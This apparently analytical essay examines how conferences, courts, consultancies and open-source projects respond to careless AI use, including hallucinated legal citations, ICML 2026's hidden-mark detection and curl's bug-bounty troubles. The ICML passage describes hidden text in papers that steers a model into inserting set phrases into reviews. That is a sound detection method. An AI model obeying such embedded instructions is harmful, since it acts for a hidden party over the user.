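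In 22 of the rejected papers, at least half of the passages looked AI-generated, but the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. Authors with similar scores who had declared their use could avoid rejection. Combining detection with disclosure in this way is sensible because it gives authors a reason to disclose.

For another 123 papers, the chairs gave authors a chance to show that they had complied. These authors had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the substance before using AI and had verified its edits afterwards. This record is much better evidence of care than a score, but a careful author who hadn't kept her drafts could not produce it. The chairs accepted that responsible and irresponsible users often look the same, but argued that the research community should not have to bear the burden of telling them apart.

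### The hidden marks at ICML 2026

ICML, a third machine-learning conference, found a way to detect some AI use with almost no risk of a false accusation. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the two rules the conference offered its reviewers. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. In small surveys beforehand, about 40 per cent of reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred to use models, so either rule alone would have displeased many people.

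Reviewers said which rule they preferred or that they would accept either. Authors could insist that their papers go only to reviewers under the ban, as long as any author who also reviewed was willing to follow the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers did not impose the ban on anyone who had strongly preferred the permissive rule.

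The organisers then placed a hidden mark in each paper. Human readers wouldn't normally see it, but a model that processed the file would tend to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers chose the phrases at random for each paper from a very large list, so a person was extremely unlikely to write both by accident. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and someone inspected every match in case a reviewer had noticed the mark and was commenting on it.

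In March 2026 the organisers announced that 506 reviewers under the ban had submitted 795 reviews containing the phrases. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Each submission had to name one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer", and the organisers rejected 497 papers because their reciprocal reviewers had broken the ban. There were 398 such reviewers, some of them named on more than one paper.

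Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban at one in 10,000. A text detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about 53 of those reviews if people had written them all. The hidden marks also avoid the base-rate problem, because they produce so few false alarms that nearly every flag is correct, however rare the offence.

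Agarwal and colleagues say that the method may catch only the most flagrant and careless uses, so their count is a minimum. Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers after the conference, and 22.5 per cent of respondents under the ban admitted to using a language model. The survey excluded people already found to have broken the ban. The organisers had caught 506 reviewers, less than 5 per cent of those under the ban. If the respondents were typical, the method caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke the ban.

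A correct flag also does not prove that a review was bad. The organisers expressly declined to judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Across both rules, 84 per cent of the survey's AI users said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully, although people tend to overstate how careful they are. Those who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what the rules allowed.

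The ban did change reviewers' behaviour. Kim and colleagues took some reviewers who had accepted either rule and randomly assigned them to one of the two. Pangram classified 48 per cent of sampled reviews from those under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 per cent from those under the permissive rule. But when papers were randomly assigned separately, the rule had almost no effect on scores or on the share of papers accepted (27.0 per cent under the ban and 26.5 per cent under the permissive rule). The ban is therefore justified less by better decisions than by keeping a promise to authors who did not want a model to read their work.

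### Punishing the co-authors

ICML's rejections raise a question of fairness because a sound paper could be rejected for one author's misuse of AI in reviewing somebody else's work, even if its other authors had followed every rule. arXiv's ban also affects every author, but for a fault in a paper they all signed. The ICML co-authors had not signed the offending review and, because reviewing is confidential, could not properly have asked to check it.

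The penalty also varied with circumstances that had little to do with the offence. A reviewer's co-authors lost the paper too, so the same offence could harm seven other people or none. Another 108 reviewers broke the ban without losing any paper, because they were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission. Under the permissive rule, 36.5 per cent of survey respondents admitted to at least one forbidden use. The organisers did not act on the marks they found in reviews written under that rule, so the reviewers most exposed to punishment were those who had agreed to the stricter rule.

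There is a serious argument for penalizing the whole team when a reciprocal reviewer breaks the rules by having a model do the review. The reviewer acts on behalf of the paper, as part of what its authors owe the conference in return for having their own work reviewed, so the team has not done its share. Removing only the reviewer from the pool would be an odd punishment, because it would excuse them from work they were trying to avoid.

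A conference could answer part of the objection by barring the offender from submitting for a year and letting the co-authors keep their submission if one of them took over the reviewing. This would take the organisers more time, and they would have to find other reviewers in the meantime. The actual penalty also caused problems, since area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews and some reviewers whose own papers were rejected could be expected to stop responding about the papers they were reviewing.

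### Checking references instead

Gatekeepers can check a text for errors instead of asking where it came from. False references are the easiest errors to find, because they can look up whether a cited paper exists. Opposing lawyers exposed the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion in much the same way, and courts that penalise fabricated citations do not need a text detector to prove the fault.

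The organisers of ICLR 2026 used software to extract the references from each submission and look them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The software wrongly flagged many real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore examined the flagged references, and program chairs then checked them all again by hand. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference, and let authors appeal.

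False alarms do less harm when checking for invented sources than when using a text detector because people can resolve them. An author accused of inventing a source can disprove it by producing the source, but one accused of using a model to write has no evidence as conclusive, and a second detector may make the same mistake as the first.

Checking the flagged references still takes time. If each of the 19,525 submissions had 40 references and the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, people would have to look up about 7,800 genuine references. At three minutes each, a single round of checking would take 390 hours. The conference would have to do this work, even though the authors could have checked their own references much more easily.

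ACL, a conference on language processing, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026 after final checks found references to nonexistent work. Its chairs said the violation was the same whether a person or a model had produced the reference. They therefore did not have to prove that anyone had used AI, and a careful author who had used it openly did not risk rejection on these grounds.

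But a paper can pass this check and still be careless. The most common fault in the work of Armin Alimardani's law students was citing a real source for a claim it did not contain, which software that only looks up references would have missed.

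## What penalties have achieved

Lawyers have kept filing false citations produced by language models since the first well-known punishment for it, in New York in 2023. If the threat of punishment can make people check a model's output, it should work on lawyers, who have years of training in legal research, sign what they file, and face an opponent who gains by finding a mistake. A judge can fine them, remove them from a case or stop them appearing in that court.

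### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply, and it invented several of the decisions he cited. Schwartz had always practised in state courts and wasn't admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document in March 2023. LoDuca read it for style but didn't look up any of the cases.

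Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge, Castel, writes in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that he searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and ordered LoDuca to produce them. Schwartz drafted an affidavit with fake excerpts from the decisions, and LoDuca signed it. The two lawyers did not begin to admit what had happened until late May.

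Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He had supposed the case might be unpublished or hard to get, and said he "just never thought it could be made up". His check had exposed the error, but he trusted ChatGPT enough to explain the result away.

Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. A lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports its legal arguments. Lawyers can dispute what counts as a reasonable inquiry, but an invented decision is never existing law, whether or not a model produced it. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of 19 American cases by the legal-data company Vaquill,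 reports that a federal appeals court publicly admonished a lawyer in March 2026 for citing three nonexistent cases. The court did not decide whether AI had produced them.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Rule 11 limits a penalty to what is enough to deter the offenders and others in a similar position. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had confessed early.

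The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would make other lawyers more careful. Two years later, he called that hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). The case was hard for lawyers to miss. By June 2026, other courts had cited it 289 times, according to a count from the legal database Lexis reported in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### What the court records count

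The fullest record of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material a model made up, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count every fake citation. By 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American.

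Vaquill (2026) downloaded the list and counted the American decisions that involved lawyers. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published Canadian decisions for any that flagged nonexistent cases, regardless of who had cited them.

| Year | US decisions involving lawyers | Canadian decisions, all parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | not covered |
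| 2024 | 14 | 7 |
| 2025 | 207 | 80 |
| 2026 | 361 (to 10 October) | 24 (to 10 March) |

Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) describes the growth during 2025 as an explosion, but growth has since slowed. The American figure for 2025 was about 15 times that for 2024, while the pace so far in 2026 would produce about 465 decisions for the year, a little over twice the 2025 figure. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin's worldwide total was about 712 in late December 2025. The total reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, so he added about five decisions a day in both periods. He adds decisions when he finds them, which may be long after a judge wrote them, but these totals don't suggest that the number is still multiplying.

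### Who gets caught

Most of the people in these decisions are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. In Canada, self-represented people submitted the fictitious cases in 87 of the 111 decisions (78 per cent).

Professional discipline doesn't apply to these people because they have no licence to lose, although a court can still dismiss their claims or make them pay the other side's costs. Many also don't know that a model can invent a case, so a penalty for not checking won't deter them. Ontario requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic, but Macintosh Zheng points out that somebody who believes the cases exist will sign in good faith. His argument is sound, though he has an interest in it because he is developing a tool for verifying citations.

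Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases from Charlotin's list, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40 per cent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The false material came from the plaintiff's side in 56 per cent of cases and the defendant's in 31 per cent. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. Half of those involved ChatGPT, but some involved products sold specifically for legal research.

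These figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up a large share of the list even if every lawyer were equally careful. A fair comparison would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents firms of each size file. There are still reasons to expect a difference. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to look up her citations, and Pfefferkorn notes that heavy caseloads and a lack of support make AI tools especially attractive to small offices.

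### Why more cases need not mean that penalties fail

The number of decisions on Charlotin's list depends on three quantities multiplied together:

decisions recorded = AI-assisted filings × share with false citations × share of those caught and reported

Penalties are meant to reduce the share of AI-assisted documents that contain a false citation. The number of AI-assisted documents and the share of false citations that courts catch and report have both grown, so the number of reported decisions can rise even while lawyers become more careful. Suppose that in one year people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents, 2 per cent contain a false citation, and courts catch and report 5 per cent of those. That produces 10 decisions. Two years later people file 100,000, only 1 per cent contain a false citation, and courts catch and report 30 per cent of those. That produces 300 decisions, although the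 error rate has halved.

There is good evidence that use has grown. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that people without lawyers brought 11.33 per cent of American federal civil cases before generative AI became available and 16.94 per cent afterwards. Researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California found AI-generated text in one in five complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*.

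Detection has probably improved too. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and Charlotin has developed an automatic reference checker. Reporting has certainly changed. His database opened only in May 2025, with 87 cases according to Cole's *Why Do AI Models Hallucinate?*, so he had to search for earlier decisions and may have missed some. Counts also differ between databases. The UNC Law Library found that at the start of June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning about hallucinated citations to 889 and Westlaw had attached one to 797.

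All three counts leave out errors that nobody noticed, and they probably overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Fabricated citations are the most common error on Charlotin's list, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. If lawyers respond to penalties by checking only that each case exists, fabricated cases could become rarer while misdescriptions of real cases remain as common as before.

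Because of the same uncertainty, no one can conclude that penalties work. A researcher could find out more by drawing a random sample of briefs from each year, looking up every citation, and comparing the error rates. The researcher would not need to know who had used AI, and the count would include errors that judges and opponents missed.

### What a fine is worth to someone who doesn't check

A penalty adds to L, the user's own loss in the inequality p × d × L > c, but only if somebody catches her. The amount it adds is

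q × F

where q is the chance that a false citation leads to a penalty and F is the size of the penalty.

Suppose a lawyer needs an hour, worth $300, to look up the 20 citations in her draft. If the model she used gets 2 per cent of citations wrong, the draft has a 33 per cent chance of containing a false one. With a better model that gets 0.1 per cent wrong, the chance is 2 per cent. Suppose also that a lookup never misses a false citation and that a fine is the only consequence she faces. With the weaker model and the $5,000 fine from Mata, checking saves her money on average if 0.33 × q × 5,000 is more than 300, where q is the chance that she is fined if she files a draft containing a false citation. For that, q has to be above 18 per cent.

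| Amount at stake | Chance of punishment needed, 2% of citations false | Chance needed, 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 30% | no chance is high enough |
| $5,000 | 18% | no chance is high enough |
| $110,204 | 0.8% | 14% |

The first amount is the median in the 158 cases involving American lawyers where Vaquill found a sum of more than $1, and the last is the largest. With the better model, if an error were certain to bring a $5,000 fine, the fine would cost her an average of only about $100 per draft, a third of what the hour is worth. As models improve, a fine has to grow to have the same effect.

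We can't calculate q because nobody knows how many lawyers filed false citations. Charlotin's list gives only a rough idea of how many have had to pay. If American lawyers filed 1,000 documents with false citations over the period, the 158 payments mean that about one in six led to a payment. If they filed 100,000, the rate was about one in 630. For a lawyer who feared only a $5,000 fine, a one-in-six chance of paying it would not quite make checking worthwhile, and a one-in-630 chance would hardly matter.

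Most lawyers risk more than a fine. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases involving American lawyers. In June 2026 a federal appeals court barred two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months, and in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the judge permanently dismissed the client's claims. Lawyers can also lose clients because of the publicity. These losses make F much larger than the median fine, but they don't deter a lawyer who thinks, as Schwartz did, that the model can't invent a case.

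Some judges have concluded that small penalties don't work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal court in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The court complained that the usual reprimands and modest fines had not been enough, according to Halgren's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track*. In March 2026 another federal court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Judges have reason to be frustrated, but they see only the lawyers whom earlier fines failed to deter, not those who read about *Mata* and began looking up their citations.

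Repeat offenders are more direct evidence of what penalties achieve, at least for the individuals. A Colorado judge fined a lawyer and his firm $3,000 in July 2025 over a document with nearly thirty defective citations, and another $5,000 in May 2026 for a similar mistake. The judge doubted that the second mistake was purely human. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers in more than one of her cases, including one lawyer who appeared in four cases within 30 days. Some of them may have filed the later documents before anyone punished them for the first.

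Penalties also depend heavily on what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Reducing penalties for honesty is a sensible way to get false cases withdrawn quickly. But a careless lawyer who plans to apologise promptly can then expect a smaller penalty, so part of the threat encourages lawyers to admit errors rather than to check for them before filing.

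Orders to pay the other side's costs have a clearer benefit, because they transfer some of the loss back to the person who caused it, whether or not they deter anyone. In *Couvrette*, $94,704 of the $110,204 was for the opponents' legal fees. The remaining $15,500 was a penalty of $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented quotations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that another judge ordered a New York lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money themselves.

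### The chair of the AI subcommittee

Richard Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware law firm. In January 2026 he filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, opposing lawyers found invented quotations and statements of law in it, and he filed a correction the next day. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge, Will (2026), wrote that the correction only removed the quotation marks and kept the false statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited a case for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, although the case was about using corporate funds for personal benefit.

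Rollo at first attributed the failure to a paralegal's review. Will replied that a lawyer cannot delegate to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program, the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. Under her court's version of Rule 11, a firm also shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless circumstances are exceptional, so she ordered the firm to explain its policies and training.

Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm's July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and that more than 200 employees had completed the firm's AI ethics training before Rollo filed the brief. Rollo had been leading a trial of a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself.

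In November 2026 Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. She did not penalize the firm, because she treated its policy and training as exceptional circumstances. She saw no point in sending Rollo on a course, because he had already taken several and led the firm's training.

Rollo must have known the rule, and he knew enough about AI to teach others. He didn't do the checking himself, and when he learned of the errors, he edited the sentences without correcting what they said about the cases. A policy that relies on an experienced lawyer's review offers little other protection when that lawyer skips it. The ruling gives other firms a reason to write policies and hold courses, which has some value, but it gives them less reason to check whether anyone opens the cases before filing a brief.

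### Who should share the penalty

Lawyers often work in groups, and judges have divided the blame in very different ways:

| Case | Lawyers who used AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | shared a $5,000 fine | the signer and the firm shared the same fine |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) | $3,000 and removal from the case | two signers paid $1,000 each |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) | no personal penalty | two firms owed $31,100 together |
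| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | reprimand, removal and referral to the bar | two signers received the same, and the firm nothing |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026) | $2,500 and $3,500, and a two-year bar from the district | two local lawyers paid $1,000 each and had to leave the case |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) | $2,500 | the firm paid nothing |

There is a strong case for penalising a lawyer who signs a filing without reading it. Unlike the co-authors whose papers ICML rejected, she has certified that she made her own inquiry. She could also have caught the drafter's mistake before it reached the court by looking up the citations. Her penalty can reasonably be smaller than the drafter's, as it was in *Wadsworth*, because she neither chose the tool nor wrote the false text.

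An American court may let a lawyer from another state appear if a locally admitted lawyer joins the case. It is harder to decide whether to punish the local lawyer, who may do little of the writing. In *Withers*, the judge punished both local lawyers even though they hadn't reviewed the documents. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The local lawyer, who wasn't fined, said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors.

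The local lawyer deserves some credit for his candour. But if lateness becomes an excuse for not checking a draft, the lead lawyers can avoid a second check just by finishing late, and he has no reason to object. A small penalty would give him a reason to insist on receiving the next draft a day earlier.

Judges have also differed on whether to sanction law firms. In Chicago, a judge ordered the firm Goldberg Segalla to pay $49,500 and the lawyer who signed the motion to pay $10,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. Gordon Rees avoided a sanction, but the judge ordered its former lawyer to send his opinion to all her clients, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. A federal judge in Oregon also declined to sanction Buchalter because it had responded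 quickly and responsibly, according to JDJournal's *Law Firm Avoids Sanctions After Filing Brief with AI-Generated Case Citations* (2025).

The argument for making firms pay is that they control things an individual lawyer often can't. They set workloads and deadlines, buy the software, and decide whether to employ someone to check citations. They also profit when a lawyer finishes a brief in half the time. If only the lawyer pays, the firm keeps that benefit and bears little of the risk. The argument against is that a firm can't watch everything its lawyers do, and if it has to pay regardless of its precautions, it may have less reason to take ones that only sometimes work.

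A judge could meet both concerns by presuming that the firm shares the penalty and reducing its share if it shows that it checks briefs, for example with records of who looked up each citation. Attendance at a course would count for less. But this rule would make no difference to the half of Pfefferkorn's firms with only one lawyer, where the drafter, the signer and the firm are the same person.

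### Consultancies

When a consultancy publishes false references, the firm usually bears the loss. In 2025 Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report costing A$439,000. It quoted words a Federal Court judge never wrote, misspelled her name, and cited another judge and several academic papers that did not exist, as Cole describes. Deloitte later refunded part of the fee. In May 2026 EY withdrew a report in which 16 of 27 citations were fabricated, misattributed or broken, and in June KPMG withdrew one after an outside analysis found that only 5 of its 45 citations checked out.

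Consultants don't certify their references to a judge, and a paying client has less reason to look for errors in a report than a litigant has to look for them in an opponent's filing. But a large consultancy has much more to lose, in both fees and reputation, than the median fine of $3,000. Nobody can tell from three reports how often such firms check their work, because the number they published without errors is unknown. In these cases, though, the time needed for checking is a poor excuse, since at three minutes each, someone at KPMG could have looked up all 45 citations in about two and a quarter hours.

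## Safeguards that do not depend on the user's care

Penalties, warnings and training work only if they make someone check. Gatekeepers and developers can instead accept people's habits and change what people gain by submitting something, who may submit it, what must come with it, and which checks software runs before anyone reads it. Courts can also make somebody other than the user pay for a mistake. These measures often burden careful people too, and some have achieved little.

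### curl and the price of a false report

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began to reward people who reported security flaws in it, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. As Chiang recounts in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (2026), a Chinese-language column on open-source projects, the programme paid more than $100,000 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities. In its first years, more than 15 per cent of reports described a real vulnerability. From 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did, which curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed on a surge of worthless AI-written reports.

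*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described one such report, from May 2025. It included a demonstration of the attack and fake output from a debugging tool. The function it identified as faulty did not exist in curl, but Stenberg spent far too long finding out that the report was false. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Even if only one report in twenty earned the minimum $500, each was worth $25 on average to its sender, who could have a model write it in minutes and lost nothing if it was false.

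Stenberg tried several other remedies before the project stopped paying for reports. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped somewhat. The payments stopped at the end of January 2026, and on 4 February Stenberg wrote that early data suggested this "may not make much difference".

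One of Brockmeier's readers proposed a deposit instead. Reporters would pay $10 and receive $20 if the maintainers accepted the report. Someone whose reports were accepted one time in twenty would lose an average of $9 per report, while someone whose reports were accepted nine times in ten would gain $8. The deposit would make careless reporters bear some of the burden they impose. Stenberg had already rejected charging reporters because collecting money from many countries and handling disputes would add to the work, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

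Later in February Stenberg reported that the flood had largely stopped. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, so he couldn't tell which change was responsible. In March the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. Reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that described real vulnerabilities recovered to 15 or 16 per cent. When someone asked on social media what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

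Better models had largely solved the problem of false reports, after the declaration form, the bans and the shaming had failed to. But the maintainers' workload grew, because the number of reports doubled and the share describing real vulnerabilities more than tripled, leaving over six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn, Stenberg (2026) says that made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. He no longer calls them slop, because most are accurate, though much too long.

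The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and returned to work they had neglected. Support for paying customers continued. Stenberg had thought worried companies might sign up for it, but none did. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause. The project could not keep refusing reports, since a release in October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one so serious that the maintainers released the update early.

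Since 26 October the maintainers have asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This shifts some of the burden to curl's users, because attackers can also read about a flaw before the corrected version comes out. Stenberg accepts that risk only for flaws below the two highest severity levels.

In early November, Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an AI scan of the code that curl had requested. The maintainers confirmed five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found the last report completely wrong because its proposed patch would have introduced the weakness it was supposed to remove. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, a far higher share than among the reports of 2025, but people still had to read all 45 to find the five that mattered for security.

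Ending the bounty therefore does not explain the improvement, and it did not keep the number of reports down for long. It removed a reward for inventing flaws, but it also ended payments to honest researchers who had found real ones. Other projects have cut payments too. The programming tool ESLint, for example, ended its paid contributor programme (Gooding, 2026, *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*).

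### Limiting who may submit

In 2026 GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, gave maintainers several ways to restrict contributions from outsiders. By February they could accept proposed changes only from people already added to the project, or accept none. In June GitHub let them limit how many proposals an outsider can have open at once. Chiang describes an October change that let them exempt people with older accounts or enough accepted work.

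A limit of two open proposals still lets a careful newcomer contribute and gives him a reason to send his best work first, whereas a rule that only members may propose changes excludes his work however good it is. GitHub also lets projects accept bug reports only from members, which worries Chiang more, because people who don't write code have few other ways to report a problem.

In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that lets a project's trusted members vouch for newcomers and block people who have behaved badly. Each project decides whom to trust and what happens to everyone else. In the strictest case, nobody can contribute until a member vouches for them. Maintainers then spend no time on patches from strangers, but a capable programmer who knows nobody in the project has to get to know someone before contributing.

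Vouching for a person is also different from checking a patch. Chiang argues that limits on entry deal with the volume of submissions but leave the problem of trust unsolved. Chiang's main examples are two attacks on widely used software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, in which the harmful versions came from accounts that people already trusted. Those attacks were sabotage, not carelessness, but a tired member who is trusted can also submit unread code, and reviewers will probably check it less closely than a stranger's.

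The maintainers of Godot, a program for making video games, chose a narrower limit. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) announced that anyone with three or fewer accepted changes would need permission before submitting a new feature or substantially reorganising existing code. Newcomers can still fix bugs and improve the documentation. The rule gives beginners less freedom, but they can earn more by having changes accepted, and a reviewer can read a small correction quickly.

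Godot's maintainers were also losing their motivation. They had put up with tedious reviewing partly because their comments helped newcomers learn, and some of those newcomers became maintainers. When a contributor only passes the comments to a model, nobody learns from them, so the time spent on the review is wasted even if the patch turns out well.

Two other projects, tldraw and Flue, have stopped accepting outside code, partly because most of it comes from AI. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that their maintainers prefer to run their own AI agents. If a model is going to write the patch anyway, a maintainer who gives the instructions herself knows what she asked for and doesn't have to work out whether a stranger understood the result. But she is now the user who has to check the agent's work, with the same temptation to approve it unread. The project also no longer gains new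 people who learn by contributing.

Conferences have also tried limits. ICLR capped its 2027 submissions at 20 papers per author and allowed each author only one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. About a fifth of the previous year's submissions had no qualified author. Reviewers accepted these at roughly half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, though many were excellent. The organisers admit that the second limit will hold back some good researchers from other fields, and that it lets qualified reviewers gain authorship of work they had no part in by lending their names to it.

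The 20-paper cap could hardly reduce the number of submissions, because fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had exceeded it the year before. Submissions rose from about 20,000 to 60,000 despite the new limits. Working alone, 3,000 people could have submitted all 60,000 without exceeding the cap. A cap per author stops a few people from flooding a conference but does little when a great many each submit slightly more.

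### Asking for evidence of understanding

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, combined a stricter cap on submissions with a test of whether authors understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the rules its 99-member programme committee adopted for 2027. Authors can put their names on at most five submissions and must send a video explaining each one. Submissions are public from the start, and authors may use language models freely if they disclose how.

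The STOC committee thought that models now make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. This concerned its members more than the risk that AI-written papers would be wrong. Even a correct paper makes for a poor conference if its author can't answer basic questions about it, because STOC exists partly to bring researchers together to learn from each other. Someone who wants only true theorems could still reasonably object that a sound proof should count whether or not its author understands it.

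Naming authors and publishing their submissions puts their reputations at risk if the work is careless, which should discourage people from sending unfinished drafts. Publication also lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. But it exposes a mistake in an honest beginner's first paper to the whole field, and naming authors lets reviewers see whether an author is famous.

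STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear on camera and talk for about 20 to 30 minutes. The recording need not look professional. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merit. The requirement could be hard on a nervous speaker or someone presenting in a second language, although STOC lets authors ask for an exception to any of the new rules.

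A video is better evidence than a declaration because it takes more effort to fake. An author can still memorize a script written by a model. A follow-up question, such as why the proof fails without one of its assumptions, would expose him, but a recording gives no chance to ask one.

By early November, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 with the new rules, and perhaps many more without them. Submissions also grew faster than at two related conferences, SODA (up 50 per cent) and ITCS (up 66 per cent). This doesn't prove that the rules failed, since nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without them. The total could also still fall, because the deadline for videos was two weeks away and authors who missed it would count as having withdrawn.

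Watching every video once would take reviewers between 555 and 830 hours, or about six to eight hours per committee member, though they will presumably watch only the doubtful ones. Authors carry most of the burden, since all of them have to record a talk, including the many who plainly understand their work. That seems fair for a conference where accepted authors have to give a talk anyway, but it would be much harder to justify for a small correction to a program.

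Universities face a similar choice between telling students how to use AI and changing what students have to do. In *Talk is cheap* (2025), Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu call the first a discursive change and the second a structural one. A discursive change gives students instructions, such as a traffic-light scheme that labels an assignment red, amber or green according to how much AI they may use. The assignment stays the same, and the scheme works only if students choose to follow it. A structural change alters how the assignment works, for example by having students develop it in stages that a teacher observes, or explain it in conversation.

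Their case rests on an argument about what assessments can validly measure, not on an experiment showing that students learn more. Several of Armin Alimardani's law students broke detailed guidelines despite sessions on checking, which gives the argument some support. A short conversation might have revealed who had read their sources. Interviewing all 72 students in the class for 20 minutes each would take 24 hours, while comparing every claim with its source, at three hours per assignment, would take 216.

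An interview would still not find every error, because a student who understands her argument may have copied a wrong date. Some students know the material but speak badly under pressure, and teachers have to find the 24 hours during a busy part of term. If the purpose of the course is to teach checking, a teacher could instead give students a draft with planted errors and grade them on how many they find. Students who asked a model to find the errors would at least have to judge which of its objections were sound.

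### Letting software do the checking

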